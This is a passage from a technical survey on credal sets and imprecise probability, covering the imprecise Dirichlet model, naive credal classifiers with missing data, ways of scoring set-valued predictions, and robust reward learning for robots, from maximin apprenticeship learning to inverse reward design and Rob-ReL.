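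Walley's model fixes s, the strength of the prior, and keeps every prior with t between 0 and 1. After updating, the category's lower probability is n/(N + s), with all s imaginary observations counted outside it, and its upper probability is (n + s)/(N + s), with all of them counted inside it.

Before any data arrive, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After 7 cases in 10 with s = 2, it runs from 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. More data at the same rate narrow it quickly:

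| Data | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 | 0.636 to 0.727 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.350 to 0.850 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.686 to 0.706 | 0.636 to 0.727 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.700 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.693 to 0.703 |

A larger s requires more data for the same precision. With s = 10, it takes 100 observations to reach the interval that 10 observations give with s = 1. The width after N observations is always s/(N + s), so s is also the number of observations needed to halve the initial width, as Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. As s approaches 0, the predicted probabilities approach the observed frequencies, so after a single draw of a red marble, the model treats the next marble as certain to be red. As s grows without limit, observations no longer narrow the interval.

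The usual choices are s = 1 and s = 2. At s = 1, the two bounds for the next observation match the frequentist limits, a result that Bernard traces to a 1964 paper. At s = 2, the set is large enough to include the uniform prior when there are two categories. These are reasons not to choose a smaller s, but they don't determine a single value.

The model improves on a single prior because its answer does not depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. In Walley's example, six draws from a bag give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. A uniform prior puts the probability of red on the next draw at 2/(6 + K), where K is the number of colours the analyst distinguishes. That is 0.25 if the categories are "red" and "not red", 0.22 if there are three colours and 0.125 if there are ten. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives an interval from 1/7 to 2/7 in every case.

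### The naive credal classifier

Marco Zaffalon used sets of this kind to extend naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers. Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying the class's frequency by the frequency of each of the new case's features within that class, which treats the features as independent given the class. Zaffalon (1999) developed the version with credal sets, and Zaffalon (2001) showed how to learn it from data with Walley's model.

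Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients, 12 with flu and 8 with colds. Nine of the flu patients and two of the cold patients had a fever. One flu patient had a rash, and no cold patient did. A new patient has a rash but no fever. Naive Bayes on the raw frequencies gives flu a probability of 1, because the zero frequency of rashes among cold patients makes the probability of a cold zero. Adding one to every count, a common correction, gives a cold a probability of 0.54. The data are the same, so the diagnosis depends on the prior. Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*, regard such prior-dependent classifications as unreliable, and the naive credal classifier is meant to identify them.

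The classifier's set of priors contains every way of dividing s imaginary patients among the diagnoses, and then among the symptoms within each diagnosis. Full Bayesian updating adds the real counts to each prior. The classifier then compares the diagnoses in pairs. Flu dominates a cold if it is more probable under every posterior, so the smallest possible ratio of flu's probability to the cold's must be above 1. The classifier applies the maximality rule to classes by returning every diagnosis that no other dominates.

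Finding the smallest ratio is easier than it sounds. The least favourable prior for flu gives every imaginary cold patient exactly the new patient's symptoms and gives no imaginary flu patient any of them. Only the share t of imaginary patients who have colds is left to choose. With k features and no missing data, the smallest ratio is the minimum over t of

[(n(cold) + st) / (n(flu) + s − st)]^(k−1) × Π n(a, flu) / (n(a, cold) + st)

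where n(cold) and n(flu) count the patients with each diagnosis, n(a, flu) counts the flu patients who share feature value a with the new patient, and the product runs over the k features.

For a patient with a fever and no rash, with s = 1, the ratio is 99/((13 − t)(2 + t)), which falls to 2.75 as t approaches 1. Flu dominates, so the classifier returns only flu. For the patient with a rash and no fever, the ratio falls to 0.32, so flu does not dominate. A cold does not dominate either, because no cold patient in the records had a rash, so its smallest ratio is zero. The classifier therefore returns both flu and cold.

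Because of the zero, a class that has never occurred with one of the new case's feature values cannot dominate any other class, however well the remaining features fit it. With many features and few records, a single unusual value can therefore make the prediction indeterminate.

Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Using Extreme Prior Probabilities on the Naive Credal Classifier*, accept the criticism that the classifier returns too many classes. Their variant uses the upper and lower probabilities of each class in its estimates for the features. In their experiments, it returned significantly fewer classes than the original and included the correct class about as often.

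### Credal trees

Decision trees don't need the independence assumption. A tree sorts cases by one feature after another until each case reaches a leaf. An ordinary tree then predicts the most common class among the training cases in that leaf. Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral introduced credal decision trees, which use the imprecise Dirichlet model to choose the features to split on. This makes the tree less likely to split on differences that rest on a few noisy cases.

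A later version by Abellán and Andrés Masegosa also returns sets of classes. At a leaf, one class dominates another if its lower probability is at least the other's upper probability, that is, if it leads by at least s training cases. A leaf with two cases of flu and one cold therefore returns only flu if s = 1 and both diagnoses if s = 2. At s = 1, even a leaf with a single training case returns a single class, so a small s doesn't guarantee cautious predictions in a tree that has grown too deep.

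Moral-García and colleagues found this kind of tree more accurate than their naive variant, but the tree also returned more classes and took considerably longer to run. The overall scores of the two did not differ significantly.

### Missing values

Missing values, like small samples, are a reason for doubt. Most software ignores them, which is harmless if they are missing at random, meaning roughly that whether a value is missing does not depend on what it would have been. A clinic's data violate this condition if, for example, nurses don't take the temperature of patients who look well. You usually can't tell from the data whether that happened.

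Corani and Zaffalon's NCC2, the second version of the naive credal classifier, lets the user declare which features have values missing at random. For the other features, it considers every possible way of filling in the missing values. Each completed data set has its own likelihood, so the classifier updates a set of priors with a set of likelihoods, and one class dominates another only if it is more probable under every combination of prior and likelihood. Corani and Zaffalon show that the least favourable completion is easy to find. For example, to test whether flu dominates a cold for a feverish patient, NCC2 assumes that every flu patient with an unrecorded temperature had no fever and that every cold patient with an unrecorded temperature had one.

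Suppose the clinic lost the temperatures of four of its nine feverish flu patients and of two cold patients without a fever. For the new patient with a fever and no rash, the smallest ratio was 2.75 with complete records. If the user declares that the temperatures were lost at random, the ratio is 1.78 and flu still dominates. Without that declaration, it drops to 0.92 and NCC2 returns both diagnoses.

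If the new case also has missing values, NCC2 requires a class to win under every possible value of the missing features. The original classifier treated missing values in the training data conservatively but treated those in the new case as random, and Corani and Zaffalon saw no general justification for this difference.

### How naive Bayes does on the hard cases

Corani and Zaffalon tested NCC2 on 18 public data sets, using half of each for training and half for testing. The data sets had no missing values, so they deleted 5% of the feature values at random and repeated this 100 times for each data set. They used s = 1. The averages below compare NCC2's results when all missing values are declared random and when none are.

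| | Gaps declared random | No assumption about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a single class | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on those cases | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Naive Bayes accuracy on all other cases | 48.4% | 74.2% |
| Average number of classes when NCC2 returned several | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Share of these sets that contained the true class | 84.0% | 97.9% |

The last two rows leave out data sets with only two classes, and the remaining data sets had 8.8 classes on average. Naive Bayes was right 80.5% of the time overall, but in all 18 data sets it was less accurate on the hard cases, where NCC2 returned several classes, than on the easy ones.

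The left-hand column is good evidence that the set of priors picks out cases where naive Bayes is unreliable. In the right-hand column, where NCC2 makes no assumption about the missing values, it returned more than one class for two thirds of the cases, even though naive Bayes got about three quarters of those right. Corani and Zaffalon acknowledge that this is too cautious and attribute it mainly to their simple way of deleting values, which was far from the worst case that NCC2 is designed to handle. When they deleted values selectively, and differently in the training and test data, NCC2 returned a single class for 49.4% of cases, but that experiment removed only about half as many values.

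More missing values led to fewer determinate predictions. On a data set with seven classes and 19 features, raising the deletion rate from 5% to 15% cut their share from 54.8% to 18.3%. Removing less useful features beforehand brought it back up to 48.8%. Corani and Zaffalon advise users to declare missing values random wherever they have grounds to.

But there is also an argument for the conservative treatment. Corani and Zaffalon built an example with a more elaborate pattern of missing values, in which cross-validation correctly measured naive Bayes's accuracy on one kind of case in the existing data. Naive Bayes could still be much less accurate on new cases of that kind, and no test on the existing data could have revealed this. NCC2 returned several classes for these cases.

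Corani and Zaffalon checked whether doubtful cases could be found more simply, from the probabilities that naive Bayes already gives. On a two-class data set with only 67 training cases, NCC2 returned both classes whenever naive Bayes gave its preferred class a probability below 75%, and on those cases naive Bayes was no more accurate than random guessing. On a different problem with 1,300 training cases, NCC2 returned a single class for about 40% of the cases in which naive Bayes gave a probability between 50% and 55%.

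The two methods disagreed even on some cases to which naive Bayes assigned a high probability. Across all 18 data sets, naive Bayes gave its predicted class a probability above 90% in 62% of cases. With missing values declared missing at random, NCC2 returned several classes for 1.5% of these cases. Naive Bayes was right on only 54% of that group, compared with 94% of the other high-probability cases. The group makes up less than 1% of all cases, but a threshold on the naive Bayes probability would miss it.

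### Diagnosing dementia

A classifier that can return several answers suits medicine because doctors can order another test. *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003) combined the original classifier with the Cognitive Drug Research system, a computerised set of cognitive tests common in dementia research. The records were largely incomplete, but the classifier's predictions were up to 95% correct. It was very effective at telling Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies, another common form of the illness.

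An accuracy like this can't be compared directly with an ordinary classifier's, because a credal classifier can raise its accuracy on single diagnoses by returning several diagnoses more often. A fair comparison also requires a score for the indeterminate predictions.

### What a set of classes is worth

The simplest score is discounted accuracy. A set of k classes scores 1/k if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise, so a correct pair scores half as much as a correct single class. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive this score from a betting game in which the house accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for a correct bet. A player whose credal classifier returns k classes without ranking them may bet on any of them. Picking one uniformly at random earns the player 1/k on average whenever the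 true class is in the set. No other strategy guarantees as much, so both sides should accept 1/k in place of the bet.

This derivation also shows a flaw in discounted accuracy. The score averages 0.5 both for a doctor who always answers "it could be either of these two diseases" and for one who always names one of the two by tossing a coin. Most patients would prefer the first, who at least doesn't mislead them. Zaffalon and colleagues explain this preference as risk aversion, because the first doctor scores 0.5 every time and the second scores either 0 or 1.

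They therefore pass discounted accuracy through a utility function that rewards steadiness. A correct single class is still worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, but a correct pair is worth more than 0.5. In 2011 they suggested that a value between 0.6 and 0.8 is reasonable. The two standard versions come from Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, and take their names from the value of a correct pair. With x as the discounted accuracy,

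u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x²

u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x².

A correct set of three classes has x = 1/3, so it is worth 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80.

Suppose 100 patients each have one of two diseases. The credal classifier names a single disease for 80 of them, 70 of them correctly, and returns both diseases for the other 20. Naive Bayes gives the same answers for the 80 and is right about 12 of the other 20, so it scores 82. A correct pair earns 0.5 under discounted accuracy, 0.65 under u65 and 0.8 under u80, so the credal classifier scores 80, 83 and 86 respectively. With two classes, the credal classifier scores higher when the credit for a correct pair exceeds naive Bayes's accuracy on the cases where the credal classifier returns both, which is 0.6 here.

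Results on real data can be just as close. Zaffalon and colleagues trained naive Bayes and the credal classifier on 5 to 150 examples of chess endgames with two possible outcomes. The credal classifier returned both outcomes 98% of the time with 5 examples and 15% of the time with 150. In those cases, naive Bayes was right 59% to 65% of the time. The credal classifier scored slightly higher when returning both outcomes was worth 0.65, but naive Bayes would have scored slightly higher at 0.6. An experiment like this can't show which classifier is better unless we judge how bad a wrong answer is.

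The right value also depends on how many predictions are judged together. A patient cares about a single diagnosis, whereas a trader who makes hundreds of decisions a day cares about the total, in which good and bad luck largely cancel out. Zaffalon and colleagues show that, for two standard utility functions, always returning every class eventually loses its advantage over random guessing as the number of predictions grows. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of prediction and also lets the user set the trade-off between accuracy and precision.

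### Observing through an imperfect test

All of these classifiers assume that the recorded data are accurate. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) found in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that this assumption matters far more for a set of priors than for a single prior.

They call the starting point of the imprecise Dirichlet model near-ignorance. At that point, the probability of the next observation can be anything from 0 to 1, but the model does restrict beliefs about some other quantities. Suppose a health authority uses the model to learn what share of a population has a disease. If the authority could observe the disease directly, the interval for the probability that the next person is ill would narrow as in the table for 7 cases in 10. But its only test sometimes misses the disease and sometimes reports it in healthy people. Piatti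 and colleagues prove that, if both errors are possible, this probability still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of results. This holds however small the error rates are, provided that the model includes them.

The cause is the same as in Cattaneo's ten trials with fallible reports, where the successes counted as errors under extreme priors. For example, a prior might give odds of a million to one that nearly everyone is ill rather than nearly everyone healthy, and a test might miss 1% of ill people and give a false alarm in 1% of healthy ones. Each negative result cuts the odds by a factor of about 100, so four would overturn this prior. But for any number of negative results, the set contains a prior extreme enough to withstand them, so the upper bound never moves. The lower bound stays at zero because the set also contains priors that just as strongly favour nearly everyone being healthy.

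With perfect observation, one healthy person refutes the claim that everyone is ill. As a prior gets closer to certainty that everyone is ill, the probability it gives to observing a healthy person falls toward zero. With an imperfect test, the probability of a healthy result has a positive lower bound, because any result could be an error. Gong and Meng's theorem about intervals that start as [0, 1] therefore applies.

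Piatti and colleagues also give the exact conditions for learning about the next case from categorical observations with the imprecise Dirichlet model. The upper probability of a class falls below 1 only after a result that is impossible in that class, and the lower probability rises above 0 only after a result that is possible only in that class. If the test never gave false alarms but sometimes missed the disease, a single positive result would raise the lower probability of illness above 0, but no number of negative results would bring the upper probability below 1.

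This objection is serious because hardly any data are free of error. A clinic estimating how common flu is will sometimes record the wrong diagnosis. If its model allowed for such errors, even at a rate of one in a million, the interval for the next patient's chance of flu would never narrow. A statistician with a single ordinary prior can ignore such a small error rate, since including it would barely change the answer. With a near-ignorant set, learning is possible only if the model leaves the errors out. NCC2's good results don't contradict this, because Corani and Zaffalon's model treats every recorded value as correct.

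Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is a doubtful starting point for real statistics, and they recommend research on priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. One such remedy is to keep t away from 0 and 1, for example between 0.05 and 0.95. This excludes the extreme priors, but someone has to choose the limits, and we can no longer claim to start from ignorance. Another remedy is to change the updating rule and drop the distributions that predicted the data worst, as a later classifier by Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani does.

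### What the calculations cost

The naive credal classifier needs little computation. Training is just counting, and Zaffalon's 2001 procedure for comparing classes is exact and takes time proportional to the number of features. Each pair of classes needs a test in both directions, so seven classes need up to 42 tests, each of which searches for a single number t.

Classification can take longer when the new case has missing values. If ten features with five possible values each are missing, the obvious method would check almost ten million ways to fill them in. Corani and Zaffalon found a faster exact method, whose classification time grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Training time still grows only linearly with the number of features.

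These savings depend on the naive assumption, which credal networks do not require. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. A credal network replaces each of these distributions with a credal set. Finding an exact bound may then require searching through combinations of the sets' extreme points. A network with 20 sets and two extreme points in each has about a million combinations, and every further set doubles the number.

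There is no known way to avoid this growth in general. Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman proved in 2005 that computing the bounds is NP-hard even for polytrees, which are graphs with at most one path between any two variables. Inference in ordinary Bayesian networks is fast on these graphs. A fast, exact algorithm does exist for polytrees whose variables all have two values. For other networks, users often have to accept approximate bounds, which can be too narrow or too wide depending on the method.

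### The Credal Discrete Classifier

Researchers have continued to work on small, exact classifiers of this kind alongside neural networks. *Credal discrete classifier* (Chen, Gilet and colleagues, 2025) starts from the discrete Bayesian classifier, which divides possible inputs into a limited number of profiles and estimates how common each profile is within each class. In the clinic, "fever and no rash" could be one profile. Because a profile covers several features at once, the classifier does not have to treat them as independent.

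The new version represents the uncertainty in these estimated probabilities with belief functions, the lower probabilities of Dempster–Shafer theory. Each decision then has an interval for its expected loss instead of a single number, and the classifier returns several classes when the intervals don't determine which is best. Chen and colleagues are concerned more with flawed data and populations that change between training and use than with small samples. On several benchmark data sets, their classifier often matched or outperformed ordinary classifiers that always return one class, and it balanced accuracy well against the share of determinate predictions.

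## 2000 to 2018: planning for the worst reward the evidence allows

A credal classifier can return several classes when the data are insufficient to identify the right one. A robot has to choose one action, so reward learners that keep a set of rewards have mostly relied on maximin. The robot's caution then depends on which rewards the feedback removes from the set.

Feedback rules out surprisingly few reward functions, because many of them, including one that is zero everywhere, fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their remedy was to use a linear program to find the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This yields a single reward, but nothing in the data shows that it is the right one. More varied evidence helps, such as the demonstrations of the same reward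 in sufficiently different environments that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study.

### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, stopped looking for the right reward and in 2007 turned the problem into a game. The learner picks a policy, and an adversary picks the reward that makes this policy look worst next to the demonstrator's. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and safety, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If V_i(π) is the discounted total of feature i that policy π collects, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

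max over π of min over i of [V_i(π) − V_i(demonstrator)].

Checking one feature at a time is enough, because a weighted average of these differences cannot be less than the smallest one. Suppose the demonstrator scores 4 on speed and 6 on safety. A policy that scores 9 and 5 would be worse than the demonstrator's if only safety mattered. A policy that scores 6 and 7 is better by at least 1 for any weights, so the learner prefers it. The learner can always copy the demonstrator, so the value of the game is never negative.

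In a driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly, had 2.23 collisions per second and kept leaving the road. An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, which matches the demonstrator's feature totals, reproduced this behavior. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road. It could improve so much because the features were defined so that speed counted as good and collisions as bad. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. But if the designer does this for every feature, any departure from the demonstrator's totals scores worse under some possible reward, so the learner can only imitate the demonstrator.

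*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the many rounds of this game with a single linear program. Its unknowns are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The constraints require visits to each state to equal arrivals there. Each V_i is linear in x, so the program maximises B subject to V_i − V_i(demonstrator) ≥ B for every feature. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′). On a 256 × 256 grid, the linear program took 589 seconds, against 1,470 for the faster of the two usual ways to play the game. With 2,304 features on a 48 × 48 grid, it took 11 seconds against 1,402.

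The linear program did worse than the game-playing method when the demonstrator was far from optimal. One demonstrator avoided collisions but drove slowly and often left the road. Averaged over 10,000 random weightings of the features, this driver scored 6.32, the linear program's policy 7.26 and the game-playing policy 8.76. The two methods have the same worst-case guarantee, but several policies can meet it, and the linear program doesn't reliably pick a good one.

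Neither method updates a set of rewards or infers what the demonstrator cares about. The adversary can choose from the same weights after a thousand demonstrations as after one, and more demonstrations only make the estimate of the baseline, V_i(demonstrator), more accurate.

### What a good demonstrator rules out

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, do use demonstrations to shrink the set. They assume that the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best possible under the true reward. The feasible set then contains every weighting w of the features, with each weight between −1 and 1, for which

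demonstrator's return under w ≥ best possible return under w − ε.

The learner maximizes its lowest return over this set, without comparing that return to the demonstrator's. Huang and colleagues show the difference with two routes and two possible rewards. The demonstrator takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under the other. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. If ε = 25, both rewards are feasible, because the demonstrator is never more than 20 short of the best. The maximin learner takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. Syed and Schapire's learner takes the top route, because the bottom one could be worth 10 less than the demonstrator's.

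The feasible set also contains mixtures of the two rewards, and ε determines which ones. At ε = 0, it includes only mixtures that make the top route at least as good as the bottom one, so the top route is worth at least 90 and the learner has no reason to leave it. For any ε between 0 and 20, the top route's worst case is 90 − ε, so a learner that allows for even a tiny demonstrator error takes the bottom route.

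In the grid tests, the demonstrator worked on a 10 × 10 map with four types of terrain, and the agent had to cross a 50 × 50 map that included a fifth. Over 100 runs, the maximin agent never entered the fifth terrain and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the demonstrator. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the agent kept further away from the fifth terrain but sometimes ended up on it.

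Another test used a cart that balances a pole, with an unfamiliar zone on either side of the centre. One demonstrator worked with only the left zone present and kept away from it. A learner that saw only this demonstrator avoided both zones, since it knew nothing about the right one. When Huang and colleagues added a demonstrator who had worked with only the right zone and moved towards it, the learner went further to the right, because the new evidence ruled out the rewards that made the right zone dangerous.

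Huang and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact maximin policy, but this algorithm is slow in practice. Their experiments use an approximate method whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Solving a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features took 325 rounds and 3,324 seconds on a desktop computer.

### A designer's reward as evidence

Many robots have no demonstrator, only a reward function that someone wrote by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

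P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training),

where β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem and a prior then give a reward posterior.

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and never thinks of lava. If the training map has no lava, reward functions that differ only in their value for lava fit the written reward equally well. The robot's posterior for that value is therefore the same as its prior, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally would treat lava as harmless.

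The agent draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. In the lava experiment, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The harder version described each cell with 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and none of them indicated lava directly. The designer assigned values of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these three terrains turned the values into a reward, which gave lava an arbitrary value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the cautious agent touched lava in far fewer runs than an agent that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier's terrain labels. The literal agent did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious agent faced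 a harder inference problem because the labels are a non-linear function of the raw numbers. It had to find a linear reward that matched the behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

The agent can pick the worst sampled reward function once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step. Picking at every step is more pessimistic, because the agent can use a reward function that penalizes lava at one step and another that penalizes grass at the next. This worked better in the tests, probably because a small sample is unlikely to contain one reward function that is bad for every kind of terrain. Huang and colleagues think the per-step method may be too pessimistic.

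Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one of the rewards can change which policy it picks. In the two-route example, adding 30 to both routes under the second reward doesn't change which route is better under that reward, or by how much. But the top route is now worth 100 under either reward and the bottom one is worth 90 or 120, so maximin switches to the top. In a task that never ends, maximin can be unable to choose at all. A reward of −1 everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so no demonstration can rule it out. If −1 is also the lowest possible reward, every policy has the same worst case.

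Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each trajectory against a baseline. A very uncertain robot stays where it is if the baseline is its starting state, and defaults to its training behavior if the baseline is the average of the features collected in training. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity of the training and test maps.

### Why some rewards never leave the set

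Huang and colleagues treat feedback as a hard constraint that a reward either satisfies or doesn't. Each piece of feedback defines a feasible set of rewards, and the learner keeps the intersection of these sets. Any of the update rules for credal sets gives this result if the learner starts with every possible prior over rewards and the feedback has probability 1 under consistent rewards and 0 under the others. Full Bayesian updating then leaves the set of all distributions over the consistent rewards. Maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that already put all their probability on consistent rewards, leaves the same set, as does a likelihood cut at any α. Dempster's rule gives the same bounds.

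The rules give different results once people can make mistakes. In the cleaning robot example from the first section, with β = 1, driving across the rug is worth 2 if the rug is harmless and −1 if it is delicate, and going around is worth 1 either way. An owner with a harmless rug drives across it 73% of the time, and an owner with a delicate one does so 12% of the time. Each crossing therefore multiplies the odds that the rug is harmless by about 6.1.

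Now let the robot start with every prior and update each one by Bayes' theorem. As on the red ground, a prior that is certain stays certain. If L(r) is the probability of the feedback under reward r, a prior that is certain of r becomes

1 × L(r) / (1 × L(r)) = 1.

This holds for any nonzero L(r), and L(r) is never zero under the Boltzmann model. The worst case for driving across therefore stays at −1 after any number of crossings, and the robot always goes around. In general, no reward leaves the set, every policy keeps its initial lower expectation, and maximin makes the same choice after any amount of feedback.

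Banning certainty doesn't help. After n crossings, some prior was close enough to certainty at the start to be nearly certain still, which is also why near-ignorant classifiers cannot learn from an imperfect test. A learner that wants to relax has to give something up. It can restrict its priors, drop the rewards or priors that predicted badly, or look at only a sample:

| Approach | What someone must choose | When the robot starts to drive across |
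|---|---|---|
| Every prior, full Bayesian updating | nothing | never |
| Only priors that put "delicate" between 0.1 and 0.9 | the range | after 2 crossings |
| Every prior, likelihood cut | α = 0.1 | after 2 crossings |
| Worst of 20 samples from one posterior | an even prior and the sample size | after 2 crossings with probability 0.59, after 3 with probability 0.92 |

Sample size affects how cautious the robot is, which is easy to overlook. After three crossings, the probability that the rug is delicate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.004. A sample of 20 will probably miss that possibility, but a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including it, and the robot would then go around the rug again. Approximating the same posterior more thoroughly therefore makes the robot more cautious. This is one reason to average over a fixed fraction of the worst cases instead of planning for the single worst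 sample, as later reward-learning methods did.

Inverse reward design fixes a prior and takes a sample. Huang and colleagues use ε as a threshold, so they don't need a prior. But if the demonstrator was worse than ε allows, the threshold excludes the true reward from the set, and no later demonstration can restore it.

### How much the feedback leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the approach its most general form. Each piece of feedback is a constraint on the reward. A demonstration might say that a policy is within some distance of optimal, and a comparison might say that one trajectory is worth no more than another. Their intersection is the feasible set. The learner also states what it wants the reward for, as a loss that depends on the true reward r and on the learner's output x. It then chooses the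 x for which

max over feasible r of loss(r, x)

is lowest. They call the lowest value the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. The same feedback can be enough for one purpose and useless for another. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one, which gives no estimate of how wrong the result might be.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M across all feasible rewards. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex problems, so the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

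The illustration for Rob-ReL is a three-lane road where an agent called Alice passes balls, squares and triangles, worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. Rob-ReL's guarantee holds here but is weak. The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers.

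The constraints here are exact, and the experiment used exact policies and transition probabilities. With finite data, Rob-ReL uses estimates instead. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with a chosen probability, its loss then exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen margin. Noisy data therefore requires a threshold again, here a confidence level.

If the desired output is a reward function, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. This centre can lie outside the set, so the robust choice may be a reward function that is inconsistent with the feedback.

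### When no demonstrator is optimal

Several imperfect people can together rule out more than any one of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator a separate declared limit on how far from optimal that person might be, and intersect the resulting feasible sets. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the intersection. It is sure to shrink if the newcomer's declared limit is below

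(share of time in situations and actions that nobody has shown yet) / (number of situation–action pairs shown so far),

on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. If the others have covered 100 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of the time on new ones, the limit must be under 0.002. This is less strict than it sounds, because the average reward on that scale is also tiny.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about what the intersection recovers. The first is that if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal one and has a low declared limit, then optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. The second applies when every seriously wrong reward conflicts with some demonstrator's declared limit, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Two common alternatives fit a single reward, either by maximum entropy or from a ranking of the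 demonstrators. Both can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data that make the first guarantee arbitrarily tight. Rankings also need one demonstrator to be better than another, so they cannot use two equally skilled people who are good at different tasks. In tests on grids and in language-model fine-tuning, the intersection method did better than the baselines.

All of this assumes that the declared limits are true. Overstating someone's skill can exclude the true reward from the set, as can happen with ε in Huang and colleagues' method. An empty intersection would reveal the mistake, but the set can be wrong without being empty, and then nothing reveals the error. Generous limits avoid this but leave more rewards in the set. Even accurate limits allow rewards that are the same everywhere and so don't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Kim and colleagues therefore add further conditions to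 choose among the remaining rewards.

### Lava and gold

The obvious objection to planning for the worst reward is that it treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Huang and colleagues' agent never entered the fifth terrain, but it would have stayed out even if that terrain had been the best on the map.

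A common reply is to plan for the worst regret against a baseline instead of the lowest return, which removes some of the pessimism. A reward function that makes every option equally bad no longer affects the choice, and an uncertain robot falls back on something sensible instead of being unable to choose. The learner can also beat a bad demonstrator, as in the driving simulator. Whether this helps with the gold depends on the baseline. Suppose the robot passes an unfamiliar object worth anything from −2 to 20, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the baseline is a demonstrator who never touched such objects, picking it up could turn out 2 worse than the baseline, while leaving it alone could be no worse, so the robot leaves it.

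Regret against the best policy for each reward gives a different answer. Leaving the object could miss out on a reward of 20, while picking it up could lose only 2, so a robot that has to do one or the other picks it up. If the object could be worth −100, the robot leaves it. Lazzati and Metelli's loss for planning problems is this kind of regret. Regret seems the better reply to the objection, but it depends on the upper end of the range as much as on the lower one. Raising the most an unknown object might be worth from 20 to 200 makes the robot pick up even an object that might be worth −100.

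Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected more from asking the designer, since a single answer about the object could make the choice between these criteria unnecessary.

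## 2018 to 2021: planning for the bad tail of a reward posterior

A maximin planner chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over a set of reward functions, however improbable the evidence makes the worst-case function. A reward posterior assigns probabilities to the reward functions. Between 2018 and 2021, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and several co-authors worked out how to use these probabilities to plan for the worst few per cent of the posterior instead of its single worst member.

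Suppose a robot's posterior consists of 20 equally probable reward functions. A shortcut earns +1 under 18 of them and −4 under the other two, and a detour earns 0 under all of them. The shortcut earns 0.5 on average, so a planner that maximizes average reward takes it. A maximin planner takes the detour, and would do so even if only one reward function in a million made the shortcut earn less than 0.

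### One prior and an average reward

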